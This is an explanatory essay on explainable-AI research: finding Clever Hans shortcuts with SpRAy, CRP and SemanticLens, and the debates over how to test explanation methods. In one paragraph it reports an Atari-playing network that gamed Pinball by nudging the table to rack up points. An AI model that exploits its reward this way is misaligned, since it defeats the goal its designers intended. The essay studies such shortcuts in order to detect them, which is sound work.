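The example of the horse pictures appears in the GCPR slides of September 2017 and in those of Samek's February 2018 talk, but neither set includes the name Clever Hans. The name became prominent with the title of the 2019 paper, and by 2025 one of Samek's keynote slides was headed "Identifying Clever Hans".

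### Finding strategies across a whole dataset

Looking through thousands of heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person may miss a strategy that the model uses for only some of the pictures. In the 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell.
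3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it. In a matrix W, write 1 for each linked pair and 0 for the rest.
4. Calculate L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each heatmap, and find the eigenvalues of L.
5. Use the eigenvalues to decide how many groups there are, assign the heatmaps to them, and look at examples from each group.

The fifth step works because the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Take four heatmaps linked in two separate pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. With one more link joining the pairs into a chain, they become 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Only one is now exactly zero, but the second is still well below the third. Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups, so the researchers look for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.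 (They use a rescaled version of L, which lets them compare classes of different sizes.)

SpRAy found four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" class. The relevance was on the horse and rider in one group, on the wooden hurdles of show jumping in another, and on the copyright tag in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. Grouping the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, because it covers only a few pixels and photographs resemble each other mainly in scene and colour.

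The tag was already known, so finding it again only tested the method. More importantly, SpRAy revealed a flaw in how the deep network classified aeroplanes. The network needs square pictures, so the researchers had padded them by repeating the border pixels, which usually added plain blue strips to the top and bottom of aeroplane pictures. SpRAy found a small group of pictures in which these strips were highly relevant to the classification. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand.

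They then tested the finding by making the pictures square in other ways. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, and sky blue lowered it much less. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain blue strips raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The aeroplane class also shows a limit of the context measure, which averages over a class and so hides what happens in a small group of pictures. By this measure, aeroplanes were among the classes for which the deep network used the least context.

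Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied networks that play Atari games. In Pinball, the network hardly used the flippers and instead nudged the table so that the ball kept crossing a scoring switch. On a real pinball machine, such nudging would end the ball. It is a good strategy for scoring points in the software, but whether it is cheating depends on what the network is meant to do.

SpRAy is only partly automatic, since a person has to recognize what a group has in common and decide whether it is a flaw. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) notes that users of the original method also had to read the number of groups off the eigenvalues, and extends the method to larger datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a simple test with handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. The heatmaps formed two clear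 groups, one for colour and one for shape. The method suits both this test and the horse pictures because only some pictures in the class contain the artefact; if every horse picture had a tag, there would be no separate group to find.

### Do half of all AI systems cheat?

Fraunhofer HHI's page on Samek lists a German press headline that translates as "Study: 50 per cent of artificial intelligence systems cheat". The figure appears to come from the March 2019 press release about the SpRAy paper, in which Müller says it is "quite conceivable that as many as half" of the AI systems in use rely implicitly or explicitly on Clever Hans strategies.

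That was a guess. The study covered only two image classifiers and a number of networks playing two Atari games, which the researchers chose as showcases. Estimating how many systems are right for the wrong reasons would require a sample of the systems people actually use. The study does support the more modest claims that respected models can have this flaw and that ordinary test scores can fail to reveal it. The press release also quotes Müller calling such systems "completely useless in practice". This is too strong for the aeroplane network, which, according to the paper, did not mainly depend on the blue strips.

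### Flaws that nobody suspects

Once somebody points out the tag, everyone can see it in the heatmap. It is harder for an engineer who receives a flawed model and doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and added an artefact (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of a single class.

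To check whether a model relied on the artefact, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as flawed if its prediction changed to the artefact's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

They then compared heatmaps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They tested four heatmap methods, plain gradients and three related methods, but not LRP. When a flawed model received a picture with the tag, the heatmaps highlighted the tag. For hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal heatmap showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81.

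However, normal models produced heatmaps similar to those of the flawed models. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the flawed model and 0.76 for the normal one, which did not use the tag. An engineer who trusted these heatmaps would have rejected a sound model. The editing experiments on the horse pictures are therefore more important, because removing the tag changes the output only if the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

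Adebayo and colleagues also gave the models pictures without the artefact, to imitate an engineer who doesn't know about it. They concluded that the heatmaps did not reveal the flaw, which is unsurprising because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. On hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave rather different heatmaps for flawed and normal models, with similarities between 0.35 and 0.39, but an engineer with only one model couldn't make that comparison.

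The last part of the study was an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible artefacts but not the other. Some participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, a gradient method. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. Others saw the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

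| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led people to reject the flawed model unless they had been warned, and even then only TCAV did. People who saw heatmaps did rate the flawed model a point lower than the normal one, but they still did not reject it.

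The study is a serious objection to showing someone a few heatmaps and expecting them to notice a flaw. It is a weaker objection to SpRAy, which goes through all the heatmaps of a class, including those of pictures with the artefact. Samek's example of the blue strips is a real case of a flaw that nobody suspected, but it is a single case, and the people who found it had invented the method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason for hope. It proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation on unknown artefacts, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective".

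### From heatmaps to concepts

A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the model recognized there. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of LRP, addresses this in three steps, which Samek illustrated in his 2025 keynote with a picture of a bird. First, it uses LRP to find the neurons inside the network that mattered most for the prediction. Then it sends relevance back through each of these neurons separately, producing one heatmap per neuron. Finally, it collects the training pictures for which each neuron was most relevant, so that the user can see what they have in common.

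In one example from the keynote, a network classified a picture as "swimming trunk", and the relevant concepts were skin, body, hair and water. An ordinary heatmap with a bright area around the swimmer's waist would not show whether the network had recognized the cloth or the skin. CRP suggests that it recognized a person in water, so it might fail on a photo of trunks in a shop window, which would be simple to test.

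Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* describes how researchers applied CRP to a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans and compared the network's concepts with the brain regions that doctors associate with the disease.

Unlike TCAV, CRP doesn't require the user to think of the concept first, which answers part of the objection by Adebayo and colleagues. But CRP still starts from individual predictions, so if none of the chosen pictures contains the artefact, the user may never find the neuron that detects it.

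### Inspecting every neuron

SemanticLens, which Samek's group published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, starts from the neurons instead. For each neuron, it collects the pictures that best represent what the neuron responds to and passes them to CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns pictures and words into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, so each neuron gets a position in a space of meanings. A user can then find the neurons closest to a typed word, label neurons automatically from a vocabulary, or compare the neurons of two models.

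The main medical example in the keynote is a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Doctors examine moles using the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution), and Samek asked whether the network follows it too. To find out, an audit compares the network's neurons with concepts a doctor would expect and shows how relevant each neuron is to the prediction. A highly relevant neuron that matches none of the expected concepts deserves a closer look.

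This comes closer to meeting the objection, because the user lists what the model should rely on and the audit finds anything else it uses, so nobody has to guess the flaw in advance. But the flaw still has to be present in the pictures used for the audit, and some neuron has to represent it clearly. One keynote slide reads "no need for human in the loop anymore", but on a later one Samek advises users to inspect the data by hand for concepts they don't understand, which he calls "dark matter". An unsuspected flaw could be among those concepts. A convincing test would be to repeat the experiment with the 200 participants and give some of them SemanticLens.

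Samek explains the purpose of SemanticLens by comparing a model to an aircraft. An Airbus A340-600 has more than four million parts, and engineers understand and document the function and reliability of each, whereas the role of most neurons is unknown. The comparison explains well why he wants to look inside the model, but it is less helpful as a description of what he will find there. Engineers design an aircraft part for a purpose and test it against a specification, while a neuron gets its role from training and may respond to several unrelated things. SemanticLens can measure how clear a neuron's role is, but it can't supply a specification to test the neuron against.

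In the same keynote, Samek divided the history of explainable AI into three waves: "Understand Prediction", "Understand Model" and "Understand Everything". Fraunhofer HHI dates them to 2012–2018, 2018–2023 and 2023 to the present. LRP belongs to the first wave, CRP to the second and SemanticLens to the third, so the scheme is largely a history of the group's own work. The waves also overlap, since the group was already teaching activation maximization, which is used to study what a model has learned about a class, in 2017.

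In 2025 a team led by TU Berlin, with Jacob Kauffmann as first author, extended the search for Clever Hans strategies to models that learn without labels, in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to heise online's *Smart Hans effect*, one of its examples concerned chest X-rays of Covid patients, where a model relied on notes at the edge of the image, as another had relied on the copyright tag. Such a flaw can spread further than one in a single classifier, because developers often build many systems on the same pretrained model. CLIP, the model SemanticLens uses to interpret neurons, learns from captions rather than class labels, so it could have hidden shortcuts too.

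## How the tutorials test explanations, and the objections

Samek and Müller pointed out on their GCPR slides that a heatmap depends on both the classifier and the explanation method. If a heatmap highlights the bottom left corner of a horse picture, the classifier may be relying on a copyright tag, or the explanation method may be wrong. People tend to prefer heatmaps that outline the object, so judging by preference would have counted against the heatmaps that exposed the tag. Samek and Müller therefore wanted an objective measure of heatmap quality.

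*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses a handwritten 3 as an example. A heatmap that colours in the whole digit looks sensible but explains little, because an 8 contains most of the same strokes. A more useful heatmap also marks the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke.

### Pixel flipping

The lecturers' main test rests on the idea that removing the features a model relies on should lower its output quickly. It works like this:

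1. Sort the pixels, or small patches of pixels, from most to least relevant.
2. Record the model's output for the class.
3. Remove the most relevant patch that is left, for example by painting it black or filling it with random values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then average the resulting curves over many images.

Montavon and colleagues summarize the curve by the area under it, so a low score is good. Samek, Binder and colleagues use the area over the curve, so a high score is good:

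AOPC = average over images of (1 / (L + 1)) Σ_k (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, and k runs from 0 to L.

The GCPR and CVPR slides report scores of 0.722 for LRP, 0.691 for sensitivity analysis and 0.523 for a random order. A higher score is evidently better. The slide text doesn't include the dataset or the formula. The dataset was probably MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because pixel flipping was introduced on MNIST, according to Bach (2016), and the slides later include the question "What about more complex datasets?" The lecturers concluded that LRP produces better heatmaps, but sensitivity analysis achieved 84% of LRP's improvement over the random order.

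The larger study used two networks and three datasets. SUN397 and MIT Places contain pictures of scenes, and ILSVRC2012 is the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. For each dataset, the researchers took 5,040 images and replaced 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of each image, with random values. They compared LRP with sensitivity analysis and with deconvolution, an older method that sends a signal backward through the network but discards negative evidence. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than a random order. The researchers attributed this to the network having learned from MIT Places, which made its gradients unreliable on pictures from another collection.

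All the methods beat the random order by more on ILSVRC2012 than on the scene pictures, except where sensitivity analysis failed altogether. A cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so it matters less which patches are removed first. LRP remained the best method at every patch size tested, from a single pixel to 19 by 19 pixels. It worked much better with an ε of 100 than with an ε of 0.01, which makes it close to gradient times input. This suggests LRP's advantage came from the modified rules rather than the basic one.

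Samek and colleagues also measured how well the heatmaps compress, since a noisy image makes a larger file. LRP heatmaps averaged about 154 kilobytes, compared with about 166 for deconvolution and 181 for sensitivity analysis. File size can only be a secondary criterion, because a blank heatmap would compress best.

In a last experiment, they found that the AOPC rose with a network's accuracy during training, and suggested that heatmaps might help estimate a network's performance without labelled test data. This link to accuracy also makes AOPC scores from different networks a poor basis for comparing explanation methods.

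### Deleting words

For text, the group removes words instead of pixels by setting a word's vector, the list of numbers that represents it, to zero. The CVPR slides by Samek and colleagues include two versions of the test. The first deletes the most relevant words from correctly classified texts, which should lower accuracy. The second deletes the least relevant words from misclassified texts, which should raise accuracy because those words count against the correct class.

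On the newsgroup posts, LRP did better than sensitivity analysis in both versions. The second version shows why signed scores are useful. Squared gradients are never negative, so sensitivity analysis can't distinguish a word that counts against a class from one that makes no difference. LRP also beat the other methods when the researchers deleted up to five words per sentence from film reviews classified by an LSTM.

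Another test for text in the GCPR slides adds up a document's word vectors, weighted by relevance, and checks how well a simple classifier can sort the resulting document vectors by topic. LRP weights scored 0.8076, standard word-frequency weights (TF-IDF) 0.6816 and equal weights 0.6208. The comparison is uneven because LRP gets its weights from a network that has already learned the topics, while the other two schemes use no labels.

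### What the order leaves out

The two-input network from the explanation of LRP shows a limit of pixel flipping. Its output for the input (1, 2) is 5. Removing x1 first gives the outputs 5, 2 and 0, while removing x2 first gives 5, 5 and 0.

| Order of removal | Outputs | Mean output (low is good) | AOPC (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 5, 2, 0 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| x2, then x1 | 5, 5, 0 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

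Ranking x1 first is therefore better. But the basic LRP rule, with scores of (5, 0), the positive-only rule, with (3, 2), and sensitivity analysis, with (25, 0), all do so. All three get the best possible result because the test depends only on the order of the scores.

One way to check the size is to average the drop in output over both orders of removal. Removing x1 lowers the output by 3 if x2 is still there and by 5 if it isn't, an average of 4. Removing x2 lowers it by 0 if x1 is still there and by 2 if it isn't, an average of 1. These averages are the Shapley values, and (4, 1) is halfway between the two LRP rules, so even this stricter test would not show which rule is right about x2.

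### Similar inputs, similar explanations

Montavon and colleagues add a second requirement, continuity. If two inputs are nearly the same and the model's output hardly changes, the explanations should be nearly the same too. They measure the worst violation as

max ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

over all pairs of different inputs, where R(x) is the list of relevance scores for x. To illustrate the requirement, they slid a handwritten 2 from left to right and added up the relevance in each quarter of the image. The scores from sensitivity analysis jumped around, while those from LRP changed smoothly.

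A continuity test does distinguish the two LRP rules in the small network. The second hidden neuron switches off when x2 exceeds four times x1. Moving from (1, 3.99) to (1, 4.01) crosses that threshold and changes the output by only 0.01. Under the basic rule, the scores jump from (5, 0) to (1, 4.01). The total change in the scores is about 400 times the total change in the inputs, and this ratio grows without limit as the two points move closer together across the threshold. Under the positive-only rule, the scores go from (1.01, 3.99) to (1, 4.01), a ratio of 1.5.

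Continuity alone is weak evidence of a good explanation, because a method that produced the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly continuous. Some of the positive-only rule's smoothness also comes from the averaging that *When Explanations Lie* criticized.

For subjects where nobody knows what a good explanation looks like, the tutorial paper suggests tuning the explanation method on a similar, more familiar task. Its example uses settings chosen on digits to explain a network that reads handwritten letters.

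### Does removal break the model?

A photograph with a hundred patches of noise is unlike anything in the training data. If the model's output falls, the noise may have removed important evidence, or the image may just be too unfamiliar. Sara Hooker and colleagues made this objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They proposed removing the pixels rated most relevant from all the training and test images and training a new model on what is left. If its accuracy is still high, the removed pixels were not very informative.

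When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, the original network's accuracy fell from about 77% to under 1%, but a retrained network reached about 64%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the altered pictures were unlike those the network had been trained on. In the retraining test, plain gradients and two other common methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. They did not test LRP.

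The problem with retraining is that it tests a different model. If someone removed the copyright tag from every horse picture and retrained the classifier, the new one might recognize horses by their shape and score just as well. The tag would then seem unimportant, even though the original classifier depended on it. The tutorials are about explaining what a particular model uses, but retraining measures what the data contain.

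The lecturers gave conflicting advice on how to remove pixels. The CVPR slides recommend an unspecific method such as random noise. The tutorial paper advises keeping the altered image as close as possible to real data, so that the network still works reliably. That paper used black patches on digits, where they blend into the black background, but the larger study used noise on photographs.

Stefan Blücher, Johanna Vielhaben and Nils Strodthoff compared 40 ways of removing pixels in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024). They found that the choice can change which explanation method ranks first. The rankings became consistent when they ran the test twice, removing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first, and took the difference. Removing pixels can make a picture look strange, which lowers the output in both runs,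 so much of this effect cancels out. The tests of AttnLRP used a measure of this kind, so they are more trustworthy on this point than the 2015 study.

### Scrambling the weights

Another objection comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an earlier paper by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output layer, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. They should change, because randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned. Plain gradient heatmaps did, but those from guided backpropagation, a relative of deconvolution, stayed much the same. *When Explanations Lie* later applied the same approach to LRP.

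Alexander Binder, Samek and colleagues replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023). They noted that the methods that do best in this check are often not those that do best at pixel flipping, and gave two reasons. First, the check rewards noise. A heatmap of random dots explains nothing, but it gets an excellent score because it changes completely each time. Second, scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Neurons that were strongly active remain so, and they are likely to have a large effect on the output even through random weights, so the heatmaps should stay somewhat similar.

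This is a good argument against ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change. It is a weaker defence of a heatmap that hardly changes, because the mathematical argument that positive-only rules lose information about the class doesn't depend on the check.

### Relevant to the model but not to the question

The third objection is about what people conclude from a correct explanation. Suppose a brain-computer interface has to detect whether a person is imagining a movement, y, which is 1 or −1. One electrode records the brain signal plus interference from eye blinks, so x1 = y + n. A second electrode, near the eye, records only the blinks, so x2 = n. The best model subtracts one from the other:

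f = x1 − x2 = y

If y is 1 and n is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and LRP gives them scores of 4 and −3. The second electrode gets a large score although its signal has no statistical connection with the imagined movement. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. A neuroscientist who saw the heatmap might conclude that the area near the eye is involved in planning movements.

Stefan Haufe and colleagues described this problem for linear models of brain data in 2014. Rick Wilming, Céline Budding, Müller and Haufe then tested a range of explanation methods on artificial data in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2022). Most of the methods gave importance to suppressors. In a 2023 paper, Wilming, Haufe and colleagues proved that many popular methods also do this in a simple two-feature problem.

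The second electrode did contribute to the decision, since setting it to zero changes the output from 1 to 4, so the score is not a mistake by the tutorial paper's definition of an explanation. For the same reason, pixel flipping can't detect the problem. The objection is therefore harmless if the aim is to check a model, but serious if the aim is to learn from the model or use it in the sciences, which are two of the lecturers' five reasons for wanting explanations.

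Müller helped develop both the objection and a possible solution. PatternAttribution, which he published with Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues in 2018, multiplies each weight by a measure of how strongly the input varies with the neuron's output. In the example, x2 doesn't vary with the output, so its score is 0, and x1 gets the full score of 1. The measure has to be estimated from a set of data, so the explanation no longer depends only on the model and the one input.

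### Tests with known answers

Another approach is to build a task in which the relevant pixels are known in advance. Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Samek did this in *CLEVR-XAI* (2022). It uses computer-generated pictures of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions such as what colour the small sphere is. Because a program made the pictures, it can also mark which pixels belong to the object in question. One of the scores is

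relevance mass accuracy = relevance inside the object / total relevance

with only positive relevance counted. The other takes as many top-ranked pixels as the object contains and measures how many of them lie inside it. Both avoid strange inputs, since nothing is removed from the picture.

Arras and colleagues compared ten methods and found that LRP and excitation backpropagation were among the best. The CVPR slides describe excitation backpropagation as a special case of LRP. Some results contradicted earlier comparisons. The test assumes that a network which answers correctly has relied on the right object, but the copyright tag shows that this assumption can fail. The assumption is safer here because the program places the objects at random, which leaves fewer accidental clues, but a network could still use other objects to rule out wrong answers.

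LRP's developers designed pixel flipping, the continuity criterion and CLEVR-XAI, and LRP did well on all three. Samek, Binder and colleagues defended pixel flipping by noting that it does not assume conservation of relevance. They also used LRP's earlier settings without tuning them for the test. But they compared LRP with weak competitors. By their own account, sensitivity analysis addresses "a slightly different problem", so it is unsurprising that LRP outperformed it.

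### Comparing the tests

Quantus (2023), a free software toolkit by Anna Hedström, Samek and colleagues, lets other researchers run such tests. Its more than 30 measures, grouped in six categories, cover most of the tests above.

| Category in Quantus | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does removing relevant features change the output? | Pixel flipping |
| Robustness | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Continuity |
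| Localisation | Is the relevance on the right object? | Relevance mass accuracy |
| Complexity | Is the explanation concise? | Related to the file-size test |
| Randomisation | Does the explanation change if the weights do? | Scrambling the weights |
| Axiomatic | Does the explanation obey a formal rule? | Conservation of relevance |

A method can do well in one category and badly in another. The positive-only rule, for example, does well on robustness but badly on randomisation. *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024* (2024), a lesson on Quantus, warns that using several measures often gives conflicting results. It introduces a companion tool, MetaQuantus, which tests the measures themselves. A reliable measure should give nearly the same score after a tiny disturbance and a clearly different one after a large one. This test can rule out an erratic measure, but it can't show whether a user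 should care more about faithfulness or robustness.

Lukas Klein and colleagues, who are outside Samek's group, compared 17 methods on 20 measures in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). They found that conflicting measures make rankings unreliable. Expected Gradients, rather than LRP, was the best method overall. It averages gradients over many reference inputs.

In the most recent results, LRP's performance depends heavily on the model and the settings. In the 2025 comparison of language models by Arras and colleagues, AttnLRP performed best on Llama 3 but worse than an older version of LRP on GPT-2. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder (2026) ran pixel flipping on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with three image networks, including a transformer. LRP's results got worse when β was too high or γ too low.

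The tutorial paper advises using a quality measure to choose LRP rules. Bach had done something similar for the Fisher vector classifier, selecting the epsilon rule with ε = 100 because it gave the best heatmaps, even though it violates conservation. Tuning is sensible, but a measure used to choose the settings is no longer an independent test of the result. A fairer comparison would tune every method on one set of images and measures, then judge it on another.
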